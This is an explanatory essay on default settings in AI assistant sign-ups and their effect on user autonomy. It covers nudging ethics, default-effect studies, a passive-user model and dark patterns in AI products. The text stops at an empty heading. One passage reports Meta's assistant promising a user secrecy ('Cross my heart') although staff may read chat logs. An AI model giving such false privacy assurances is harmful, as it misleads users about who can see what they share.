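# Default choices in AI assistant onboarding and their effect on user autonomy

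## What onboarding defaults are and what autonomy requires

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Onboarding is the series of screens, prompts and settings a person encounters between first opening an assistant and using it routinely. It also includes prompts that appear later when terms or features change. Most of the settings are preset. The default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, which on a sign-up screen usually means pressing "continue" without changing anything.

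A feature is opt-in when it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out when it runs until the user turns it off. In 2025, Anthropic changed the setting that lets it train its models on consumers' Claude chats from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks online terms. A designer can also use active choice, where nothing is preselected and the user must pick an option to continue. Choice architecture is the general term for how a designer orders, words, presets and displays options.

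### A composite sign-up

The sign-up that follows combines settings from several real products with invented details.

A person turns on a new phone and finds an assistant already installed, which opens with a long press on the side button. Nobody asked which assistant the person wanted, and pressing "continue" through the phone's set-up keeps this one. The app's default account is the one the phone already uses. Pressing "continue" there signs the person in, accepts the terms and saves future conversations to that account.

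The next screen offers account linking, which gives the assistant access to data in other accounts, apps or contact lists. Here the composite follows Gemini, which leaves app connections off by default, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. A user who selects "Continue" therefore leaves mail and photos unconnected.

Memory, which stores facts or past chats for use in later conversations, is instead on by default. A short notice explains that the assistant will remember useful details, and pressing "continue" leaves the feature on. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini's use of past chats starts on even for someone who pressed "Not now" on the wider offer to link accounts for personalization.

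The next default is the training switch, which decides whether the provider may use a person's chats to train its models. New Claude users see it during sign-up with training already on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Clicking "Continue" without changing it therefore grants permission. Anthropic (2025) also extended data retention to five years for users who allow training, and told existing users that after October 8, 2025 they would have to choose a setting to keep using Claude. A required screen like this offers an active choice only if the switch isn't already set to on or off.

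The persona is the name, voice, tone and manner an assistant presents. In the composite, a menu asks what the person wants the assistant for, and pressing "continue" without selecting anything produces a warm, chatty voice under a name the company picked. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) shows a similar menu in the companion app Replika, where users can select "mental wellbeing or stress management". Last, the composite's empty chat opens with four suggested questions above the keyboard. Pressing "continue" sends none of them, but they are the only topics in view while the person decides what to ask.

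That makes seven presses of "continue", and only the linking screen has left a feature off.

### Whether a designer can avoid setting a default

Few of these presets could be removed, though some could be set differently. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food changes what people take. She has to choose some order, whether to benefit the customers, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, and they doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. An assistant's designer is in much the same position, because memory must be either on or off when the first message arrives, and the reply must have some tone.

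Thaler and Sunstein argue that requiring everyone to choose, instead of setting a default, is also a design choice with its own effects. In the retirement savings plans they discuss, requiring a choice led to more enrolment than opt-in but less than opt-out. Many employees would also rather not decide, so forcing them to is somewhat paternalistic. Still, Thaler and Sunstein suggest requiring a choice when the designer does not know what most people would choose, or when the default affects people's choices so strongly that the designer cannot use those choices to decide what the default should be.

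By that advice, the training switch is a good candidate for active choice because it has two positions, a sentence or two can explain it, and the assistant works either way. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults and concluded that forced active choosing can reduce both the welfare losses and the loss of autonomy that an existing arrangement causes. The persona is a poorer candidate because someone who has never talked with the assistant has little basis for choosing its manner. A reasonable default with a prompt some days later probably serves better. The number of such screens in a sign-up also has to be limited, because a person facing twenty compulsory questions may tap whatever ends them soonest, and the order of the buttons would then influence their settings as the preset did.

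### Three senses of autonomy

Presets change what people end up with, sometimes by a wide margin. Whether that harms their autonomy depends on what autonomy means, and writers on nudging (steering people by how choices are presented while leaving every option available) have used the word in several ways. In *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging*, Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues (2018) identified 280 considerations about autonomy in 33 articles and grouped them into three conceptions. Freedom of choice concerns which options are open and the environment in which a person chooses. Agency is the capacity to deliberate and to decide for one's own reasons. Self-constitution concerns a person's identity and self-chosen goals, and how they shape their life over time.

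A training switch that is on at sign-up can respect a person's freedom of choice, since they can turn it off with a tap, and still fail to respect their agency. Someone who pressed "continue" without taking in the switch has not decided whether to leave it on. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer describes the worry that nudging a person, whether for public policy or private profit, may undermine their ability to reason well.

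A user can also act on her own reasons without control over a setting. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organizations, the "improved memory" feature is off by default, and only the workspace's owners and administrators can make it available. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the company's agreement on patient data does not cover the feature. A nurse who reads this may entirely agree with leaving it off, and so acts on her own reasons even though she can't turn it on herself.

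Self-constitution can suffer even when the other two are in good order. Suppose a user knows that memory is on, likes it, and could turn it off in a minute. ChatGPT may then add remembered dietary preferences to a restaurant search. This is convenient at the time, but over some years the user sees fewer of the places that might have changed those preferences. Schubert (2015) argues that nudges hardly compromise autonomy, properly understood, and that their real danger is the risk of weakening people's ability to make themselves into who they are. The restaurant example is conjecture, but it is plausible, since Lemken cites a few experiments in which a default kept influencing people after the original conditions had returned.

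### Steering for people's good and steering them unseen

Thaler and Sunstein argue for using defaults because people make choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and enough willpower. Since some default has to exist, they say, the designer should pick one that leaves people better off and is easy to opt out of. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defines "better off" by the choosers' own judgement.

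It is hard to know what that judgement would be. When costs and benefits can't be studied directly, Thaler and Sunstein propose giving people what the majority would pick if asked outright, making everyone pick, or adopting the arrangement that the fewest people leave. A low rate of leaving is decent evidence that people are content with a pension, where money is deducted from each pay slip, but it is much weaker evidence for a software setting, because people may never have found the menu.

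*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues against hidden influence. It defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Persuasion gives a person reasons, and coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives, but the target of either usually knows what is going on. A manipulated person doesn't, and feels played when they find out.

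*Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by the same three writers, illustrates the difference with a person who loves martinis but would rather not drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting but not manipulating, because the person can see what they are doing and resist or give in. Other friends, who know about the wish not to drink, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is bound to see them. These friends have manipulated the person, even though they mean well and the person makes what he or she considers the better decision.

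The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author, has objected that "hidden" is too vague to define manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs need not explain the psychology that makes them work, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there, and the guess is right. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to move smokers on to drink, the influence would have been hidden. Nobody notices every setting in software, so by the same reasoning a setting should be judged by whether a user's reasonable guess about it would be correct.

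Susser and colleagues are closer to Thaler and Sunstein than they seem. They regard many nudges, such as nutrition labels, as harmless. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" but say it may still be justified. They disagree with Thaler and Sunstein mostly over whether such a nudge involves a harm that somebody has to justify.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an assistant ships with training on users' conversations turned off, and a user never learns that the setting exists. Thaler and Sunstein could approve of this default if most people would choose it, although the option to change it means little to someone who doesn't know about it. The default doesn't seem to meet the definition of manipulation, even though the user is unaware of it and inertia keeps it in place. A person who hasn't thought about the matter probably assumes that a private conversation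 stays private, and the default makes that assumption true.

People dislike the idea of unnoticed influence. In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder report experiments in which participants expected a default nudge to violate autonomy. In a study with 750 participants, this expectation was weaker when the researchers did not explain that most people are unaware of such influence. Participants were predicting how a nudge would feel, so the results are little evidence of what a nudged person loses.

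Another argument for the protective setting, which does not require guessing anyone's preferences, is that starting with training off keeps more options open. Users can allow training later, but they cannot fully undo it once it has happened. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that a person's data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. The drawback of starting with training off is that some people who would gladly have contributed their chats never do.

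In the reverse case, the provider presets the switch to on because it wants the data, but the switch is in plain view, clearly labeled, and can be turned off with one tap. Susser and colleagues would have trouble calling this manipulation. Claude's label is "Help improve Claude", and a user who reads it can work out who benefits. Others would be less lenient. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, for example, holds that even a blatant guilt trip is manipulative, a view Susser and colleagues reject.

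Thaler and Sunstein's defence of paternalistic defaults does not cover a default that shares users' data to train models. They call a policy paternalistic only if it aims to make the affected people better off, and making it easy to opt out does not give it that aim. A provider can reply that better models help users, which is true, but each user benefits from other people's data whether or not they share their own. The benefit is therefore a weak reason to turn sharing on for any particular person.

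Lemken found that transparent defaults are about as effective as undisclosed ones, so telling people about a preset can answer the complaint that it is secret, but the preset still steers them. The stronger complaint is that the provider undermines users' agency by answering a question they have not considered, and answering it in its own favour, when an active choice would have taken them one tap.

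### Dark patterns, in interfaces and in conversation

A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface that deceives or manipulates users, or makes a choice against the provider's interest needlessly hard. Moving a visible one-tap switch four menus deep would make it a dark pattern under this definition. Not everyone defines the term this way, and according to *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), researchers had described objectionable interfaces in detail but paid less attention to what makes them wrong.

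Joshi and colleagues explain that legal definitions of dark patterns focus on unfair or deceptive commercial practices that get a person to hand over something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers use broader definitions that also include cumulative and psychological harms that consumer law may not cover. The legal and design definitions don't automatically map onto each other. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) mapped 59 known patterns onto the kinds of autonomy violation that the Act prohibits, and identified eight additional design factors that help determine when a pattern amounts to a violation.

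Joshi and colleagues use the wide design sense in their May 2026 taxonomy for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on other technologies, kept those relevant to chatbots, worked out how each could appear there, and grouped the resulting 37 under five headings. One heading, "Bad Defaults", covers preselected settings that favour the platform over the user, and its leading example is having training switched on.

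The taxonomy lists possible dark patterns, including some that the researchers had not found in any chatbot, such as charging users to keep what they already have. Its examples come from press reports, documented products and the researchers' own trial prompts, which they describe as indicative because a chatbot's answers vary between sessions. The report refers to the "prevalence" of dark patterns but does not measure it. The taxonomy is also broad enough to include ChatGPT and Claude asking for room dimensions after a question about furniture, which many users would consider helpful.

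The catalogue's most useful addition to the older idea concerns intent. A designer chooses where to place a button, but a language model generates a chatbot's sentences from statistical patterns, influenced by its training data, later tuning, the provider's standing instructions and the user's words. When the CDT researchers told Meta's assistant that they wanted to share a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may have access to chat logs. Perhaps nobody at Meta intended that reply. If so, it falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intention, but it still misleads the user as a false privacy notice would. The lack of intent would not clear the company of responsibility, because developers can tune a model for engagement or warmth, and Joshi and colleagues take the differences between platforms as a sign that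 design choices matter. Even if a provider's privacy screen is honest, its assistant can contradict it in the first conversation.

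## How strongly a default changes what people choose

A preset's effect on autonomy depends partly on how many people's choices it changes. The usual measure is the default effect, which is the share of people who choose an option when it is the preset minus the share who choose it when the alternative is the preset. If 70% of users leave the training setting on when it starts on, and 20% turn it on when it starts off, the default effect is 50 percentage points. Much of the best-known evidence comes from organ donation and pensions, where a government or an employer sets the default.

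### Donors and pensions

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. One group was told the state's default was to be a donor, another was told it was not to be one, and a third had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one click. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 82% chose donation when it was the default, 79% when they had to choose, and 42% when the default was not to donate. The difference between the two defaults was therefore 40 percentage points.

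Differences between countries look larger still. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports sign-up rates in the high nineties in countries with opt-out organ donation and in the tens in countries with opt-in. But registrations don't always lead to transplants, because families can object and hospitals may lack the means to use an organ. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than the gap in registrations. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of opt-out donation policies, also treats the default as one factor among many and stresses investment in health care infrastructure.

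Another weakness of the 2003 experiment is that it asked about an imaginary decision. In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) connected their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so that participants' answers changed their real status. Among the 377 people who were not donors at the start, registration was 2 to 4 percentage points lower with a compulsory yes-or-no question than with an opt-in box, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kessler and Roth also found no overall gain in registration when California, New York and Hawaii changed the form of the question. These results cast doubt on the 2003 gap between compulsory choice (79%) and opt-in (42%). Kessler and Roth could not test the 82% rate for opt-out, because US law requires a donor's explicit agreement.

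The pension evidence comes from decisions about real money. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company's 401(k), a retirement plan that takes contributions from employees' pay. From April 1, 1998, the company automatically enrolled new employees unless they declined, with 3% of their pay going into a money market fund. After 3 to 15 months of service, 86% of these employees were in the plan. Among employees hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves, 37% were in the plan at the same length of service and 49% a year later. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference to participation.

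Of the participants who joined under automatic enrolment, 76% were also contributing the preset rate of exactly 3%, which only about one in ten of the other participants used. Some of those automatically enrolled would have saved more without the default. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees contributed 3% because of the default and would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Automatic enrolment raised participation most among low-paid employees. Across pay bands, participation ranged from 13% to 68% among employees who had to sign up, and from 80% to 95% under automatic enrolment.

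### Effort, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz and colleagues use an earlier framework in which defaults work through the effort of switching, endorsement and endowment. Effort is the most obvious cause. To leave a preset, a person has to notice it, work out which setting they would prefer, and find and use the control. These steps take effort now, while the benefit usually comes later, so people put them off and keep the preset without having compared the options.

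Endorsement means that people read the preset as advice. A new employee sees 3% on the form, assumes the company picked the figure for a reason, and keeps it. Madrian and Shea believe many employees in their study did this. Such a person may have thought carefully about the choice and still keep the preset.

Endowment means that people feel they already have the preset option. They then judge the alternative by what they would give up, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which just labelling a policy "status quo", at random, made it more attractive. Endowment can grow as a person lives with a setting, so it should be fairly weak on someone's first day with an assistant and stronger when the provider proposes a change a year later.

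The effect of making a default easier to change, for example by moving its control from a buried menu to the first screen, should depend on which of these causes is at work. The default should lose much of its influence if people keep it because the control is hard to find, but little if they take it as advice or feel they already own it.

Distrust of the provider should have a different pattern of effects. It should weaken a default that works as advice, and may even reverse its effect if people take the preset as a sign of what to avoid. It should do less to a default that works because changing it takes effort. A suspicious user has more reason to look for the switch, but still has to find it. There is no obvious reason for distrust to remove a sense of ownership. Some evidence supports the prediction about advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well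 on people who distrusted whoever had set them, and White and colleagues list a 2004 study by Brown and Krishna in which the effect reversed among sceptical consumers.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment in Afghanistan that separated several of the causes. The researchers worked with the country's largest mobile phone operator on a savings account that took contributions straight from employees' pay. They used an open lottery to start 949 employees at either 0% or 5% of salary, so nobody had a good reason to read the starting rate as advice. To switch, an employee only had to tell the human resources department in person or by phone, text or email. Two months after the launch, employees who had started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing than those who had started at 0%. Offering to add 50% to every contribution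 had about the same effect.

A default can therefore have a large effect even when it carries no endorsement and switching takes only a text message. Blumenstock and colleagues attribute the remaining effect mainly to mental effort combined with procrastination. Reminders by text message changed little. The only intervention that got people to switch was a financial consultation, and the part most closely associated with switching was a calculation of how much they would save at different rates. Employees who gave more weight to immediate rewards were also more likely to keep their default. Endowment was not among the five explanations the researchers compared, so it may account for some of the effect. Even so, the result suggests that a one-tap switch may not make a default harmless, because users may not know what difference switching would make.

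### The average and the spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. If the outcome is an amount of money and the amounts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means that the average person in the opt-out group gives or saves more than about 75% of people in the opt-in group do.

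For yes-or-no choices, the researchers converted percentages into d with an arcsine formula. If p₁ is the share choosing an option when it is the preset, and p₀ the share choosing it when it isn't, then

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same d can correspond to quite different percentage-point gaps. A d of 0.68 could mean a rise from 33% to 67%, from 50% to 81%, or from 5% to 29%. In the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the average gap was 27 percentage points.

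The average effect of defaults is large by the standards of the field. Jachimowicz and colleagues compare it with a pooled d of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating. But the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant positive effect, ten found no significant effect and two found a significant negative effect. White and colleagues describe a study in which 52% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against HPV when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not.

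Defaults changed consumer choices more than environmental ones. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that this is because people care less about, say, which search engine they use than about the environment.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how much each study's default was likely to work through effort, endorsement and endowment. Effects were larger where the coders saw endorsement or endowment, but effort made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to leave the default. Governments do vary this, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement.

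*The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of 92 studies, found a slightly smaller average effect, d = 0.59. The effect was stronger in Western samples than in Eastern ones.

### The dispute over publication bias

An average of published studies will be too high if journals publish the experiments that worked and the failures go unpublished. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudges and reported an average effect size (Cohen's d) of a little over 0.4. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that the average fell close to zero once they corrected for publication bias. In another reply, Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues focused more on how much the effects varied, arguing that there was no reason to expect nudges to have large and consistent effects.

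The exchange doesn't settle how large default effects are, because the pooled studies also covered reminders, labels and other nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues had already checked for publication bias in studies of defaults alone. If small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, the small ones that are published should cluster above the average effect. They found that the small studies clustered below it. When they added estimates for eight studies that seemed to be missing, the average rose to 0.80. A similar correction by Zhao and colleagues raised their average from 0.59 to 0.74.

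Neither corrected figure deserves much confidence, because correction methods are unreliable when the true effects vary this much. The large single studies are better evidence, because the 49-point gap at the company Madrian and Shea studied and the 40-point gap in Afghanistan don't depend on pooling results. It is hard to believe that defaults generally have no effect, though 0.68 may well be the wrong estimate for a given screen.

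### Two seconds and three years

White and colleagues suspected that some of the variation comes from how long people take to decide. They asked 119 people to imagine giving a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. With two seconds to decide, 73% chose to give when giving was the default and 31% when it was not. With unlimited time, 50% chose to give when it was the default and 57% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they repeated the study with 222 people, the default raised giving from 32% to 86% with two seconds to decide, and from 57% to 74% with unlimited time.

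In an experiment with real ten-cent donations and no time limit, the default had no overall effect. People who decided in less than 1.6 seconds gave more often when giving was the default, while those who took longer than 3.9 seconds gave less often when it was. Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so White and colleagues then set the decision time themselves.

Ten cents is a tiny stake, and someone with two seconds may fail to reach the other button. The pension results need not contradict White and colleagues, because employees had months to opt out but those who never opened the form spent no time on the decision. A sign-up screen is probably closer to the hurried condition, since the person wants to get to the assistant even though nobody imposes a time limit.

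The effect of pension defaults on savings shrinks over several years. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 US retirement plans and a representative UK panel. At 12 months, automatic enrolment had raised participation and contributions, as earlier researchers had found, but at 36 months the average gain in savings was modest. Choukhmane explains that people outside automatic enrolment can make up for missed contributions by contributing more later, so delay costs them less than it seems to. A switching cost of about $250 can therefore explain their inertia, whereas explanations in previous studies required a cost of thousands of dollars.

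In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a savings default's effect remained after people changed jobs. They compared 62,430 employees hired at nine US firms in the year after a new default was introduced with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Across all nine firms, some of which also raised contributions automatically over time, the increase was 77% smaller than the assumptions of the early studies would imply.

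Part of the reason was that employees without the defaults raised their own contributions. Many employees also left before they had full rights to their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of their balances. Many also resisted the automatic increases. In a wider set of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

The effects of software defaults could fade more slowly than those of pension defaults. A saver can make up for missed contributions later, but past training on a user's chats cannot be fully undone. People also have to think about their pension again whenever they change jobs, while they may never revisit a privacy setting.

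### A simple model of passive users

The size of a default effect does not reveal whether the people who kept the preset would have wanted it. A little algebra helps to separate the two. Suppose that a share s of users keep whatever the designer presets. The rest choose for themselves, and a fraction q of them choose option X. The share ending up with X is then

p₁ = s + (1 − s)q when X is the preset, and

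p₀ = (1 − s)q when the alternative is the preset.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s = p₁ − p₀, so in this model the default effect equals the share of passive users. The second line then gives q = p₀ / (1 − s).

In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, p₁ was 0.82 and p₀ was 0.42, so s = 0.40 and q = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This means that 40% of people keep whichever option is preset, and 70% of the others choose donation. In the group with nothing preset, 79% chose donation, which helps estimate what the people who keep the preset would want. If a compulsory question makes them choose too, and a fraction r of them choose donation, then 0.79 = 0.42 + 0.40r, so r = 0.37 / 0.40, or about 92%.

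Compared with active choice, presetting "donor" raises the total by s(1 − r), which is 3 points, while presetting "non-donor" lowers it by sr, which is 37 points. The same 40% of people are passive in both cases, but nearly all of them would have picked "donor", so only the first preset matches their preference. The direction of a default therefore matters as much as its strength. Judging a training switch requires knowing both how many people leave it alone and what those people would choose if asked.

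However, the 92% comes from a hypothetical decision. When Kessler and Roth used real registrations, the compulsory question did no better than the opt-in box. In the model, this means sr is close to zero, so either few people were passive or most of the passive ones would decline when the decision was real.

The value of s can also change over time within a population. In Madrian and Shea's data, participation was 86% under automatic enrolment and 37% among earlier employees, who had to opt in, so s = 0.49. A year later, 49% of the earlier employees had joined. If participation under automatic enrolment stayed at 86%, s had fallen to 0.37, so some employees who seemed passive were only slow to enrol.

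The model assumes that the same people would keep the preset whichever option it was. This assumption fails if one option is harder to leave than the other, for example if leaving one takes a notarized form and leaving the other takes ticking a box. The model also assumes that passive people who are required to answer will choose what they already wanted, though some may just press a button to get past the screen. Finally, it assumes that the preset doesn't influence people who choose for themselves.

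Endorsement breaks that last assumption, because a person who takes the preset as advice is making a choice, and the advice changes it. Let q₁ be the fraction of active choosers who pick X when it is the preset, and q₀ the fraction who pick it when it is not. The default effect is now

p₁ − p₀ = s + (1 − s)(q₁ − q₀).

Suppose instead that only 20% of people are passive and the others treat the preset as advice, which raises the share of them in favour of donation from 52.5% to 77.5%. The totals are again 42% and 82%, the same as if 40% were passive and nobody had taken advice. The difference matters for autonomy because people who follow advice have at least made a decision, but researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the totals alone.

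Distrust makes q₁ smaller than q₀, which hides passive users. In the vaccination study, the default effect was −23 points. A share of people can't be negative, so unless the result was due to chance, the preset must have put some parents off. A researcher can avoid this problem with a lottery like the one in Afghanistan. A provider could do the same by randomly assigning a switch's starting position and telling users it was random.

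### Privacy and consent settings

Cookie banners, which ask a website's visitors to allow tracking, closely resemble onboarding screens. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues reported experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, in which preselected options had a large effect. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking if every box started empty and each purpose needed its own consent. In the model, p₀ is then almost zero, so nearly everyone who "consents" through a preticked box has merely left it ticked. Many visitors ignore the banner and read the page, so the result does not mean that 99.9% of people object to tracking.

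Midas Nouwens and colleagues instead varied the effort of refusing. In a small field experiment with 40 participants, published in 2020, removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although visitors could still refuse on a later page. Blumenstock and colleagues found that a large default effect remained even when switching was easy. The results are compatible because most of the effort in choosing a savings rate is thinking, which easier switching doesn't reduce, whereas most people give a cookie banner no thought, so clicking is the only effort involved.

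Defaults can have no effect on people with firm views. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Lai and Hui in which privacy-conscious internet users made much the same choices whether they had to opt in or opt out, with no significant difference between the two. A default that shares data will therefore mostly affect people who have not formed a view.

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but the 27-point average is a reasonable first guess for a yes-or-no setting at sign-up. The effect could well be larger for a setting that controls whether chats are used for training, because people encounter it in a hurry, often without a settled opinion or an easy way to tell how it will affect them. The effect could also be smaller, or even reverse, after a public controversy over how a provider uses people's chats, because users might then see the default as a warning.

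## How people come to use one assistant and one model

For many people, the first default is the assistant itself, which is often in place before they see a sign-up screen. A phone maker may have installed it, a company may have built it into software they already use, or their employer may have bought it. Other people choose an assistant themselves. These routes differ in how much choice they leave people and how hard it is to switch later.

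### Routes to a first assistant

A phone maker can preinstall an assistant and assign it a button. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones come with Google's Gemini, which opens with a long press on the power button, as Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) note in *Imposing AI*. To replace it, the owner has to install another assistant, find the phone's list of default apps and select the new one. This takes a few minutes if the owner knows the list exists. A wake word, the spoken phrase that starts an assistant, is harder to reassign because it usually belongs to one product. On a smart speaker, changing the assistant generally means buying a different speaker.

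Users don't have to install an assistant that is built into software they already use. Google shows AI summaries above its search results, Meta has put its assistant in WhatsApp, and Microsoft has added Copilot to its office programs. A person can open a competitor's app instead, but may then have to copy text back and forth, and the built-in assistant remains. Avoiding it altogether can mean changing search engines or persuading friends to use another messaging app. Bundling can also affect the price of office software. Beignon and colleagues cite Microsoft's January 2025 announcement of a 43% price rise for personal Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Australia's consumer regulator later sued Microsoft over how it had presented the plans with Copilot.

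When an employer buys the assistant, an employee may have no way to switch. Administrators of ChatGPT's business workspaces can also control which models people can use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. An employee who prefers a competitor has to persuade the employer or use a personal account, which may break the rules on confidential data.

People who download an assistant themselves have at least decided to get one. They can switch by downloading another and usually creating a new account, but the information the first assistant stored about them doesn't carry over.

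### AI added to apps people already use

Beignon and colleagues, three design researchers in France, spent four months from September 2024 collecting 90 examples of AI features that companies had added to 53 existing apps and programs. The examples came from software they used themselves, from friends and colleagues, and from an open call on Mastodon. The researchers deliberately give no counts, because the collection reflects the software they happen to use. It is good evidence that certain techniques exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

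Some techniques only make AI more visible. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, AI features take up nearly a third of the toolbar. Other techniques give AI privileges that comparable features lack. Snapchat keeps its assistant at the top of the chat list and doesn't let users remove it, while inactive conversations with friends move down. WhatsApp's search bar, which people used to find contacts and old conversations, now also leads to Meta's assistant.

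In other cases, people get AI without asking for it. Pressing the space bar in Notion can open the AI assistant, while other commands need a slash, so users can easily start the assistant by accident. A new Notion database also comes with an AI summary field, which users can "ignore" but, unlike the other fields, can't delete. The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's activities with no option to turn them off. Refusals are often temporary too, because the buttons offer "maybe later" where a person might want "no".

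Beignon and colleagues match these techniques to known dark patterns, such as nagging and bad defaults. Their main objection is environmental, because more AI use takes more electricity and water. They concede that deception is not really the problem, since users know they are using AI. A reader who doesn't share the environmental concern can still object to Strava's comments on grounds of autonomy, because users could not refuse them. That objection is weaker for Notion's toolbar, where something has to come first, as in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria.

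A company that counts every opening of its assistant as use will also count accidental presses of the button, so a high usage figure may partly reflect where the button is.

### What people use and why they say they use it

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked about particular chatbots in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 US adults surveyed use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Gemini was used by 24%, Copilot by 17%, Meta AI by 14%, Grok by 8% and Claude by 6% (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

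These shares imply that many people use more than one chatbot. ChatGPT's 44% and Gemini's 24% add up to 68% of adults, but only about 50% use any chatbot, so at least 18% of adults, or more than a third of chatbot users, must use both. The share of people who use several assistants is probably higher, since this counts only one pair. But the question was whether people "ever" use each chatbot, so someone who mostly uses ChatGPT and tried Gemini twice may count for both.

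Differences in use by age suggest that placement matters. ChatGPT use falls from 61% among adults under 30 to 19% among those 65 and older, and Claude use falls from 10% to 1%. Meta AI use falls only from 14% to 10%. Copilot use is 17% in the youngest group, peaks at 22% among people aged 30 to 49, and is 19% among those aged 50 to 64. One would expect this if people encounter Meta AI in messaging apps and Copilot at work, regardless of their interest in new technology. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks. But age is related to many other factors, so these differences are only weak evidence that placement matters.

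More adults read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. Six in ten say they read the summaries, so at least one adult in ten reads them without using a chatbot. Another 10% aren't sure whether they have read one, which is understandable because the summaries appear on a familiar page without being requested.

Gottfried and colleagues gave people who don't use chatbots a list of five possible reasons. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, a larger share than for worries about data privacy or accuracy. Fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use them. These answers concern chatbots in general, so they can't explain why a ChatGPT user hasn't moved to Gemini. About seven in ten non-users also thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, though they may end up using one if it is added to an app they already have.

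People's reactions to a changed default can be more informative than their predictions of how they would react. EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI* reports that in May 2026, after Google made its search page the starting point for its generative AI services, US installs of DuckDuckGo's browser and search app averaged 18.1% above the previous week's from May 20 to 25. On iPhones, the average rise was 33%. Some people evidently disliked the change enough to install something else. But six days of install figures don't show how many people kept using DuckDuckGo, and because it is much smaller than Google, the rise could represent only a tiny fraction of Google's users.

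### Trying a rival search engine

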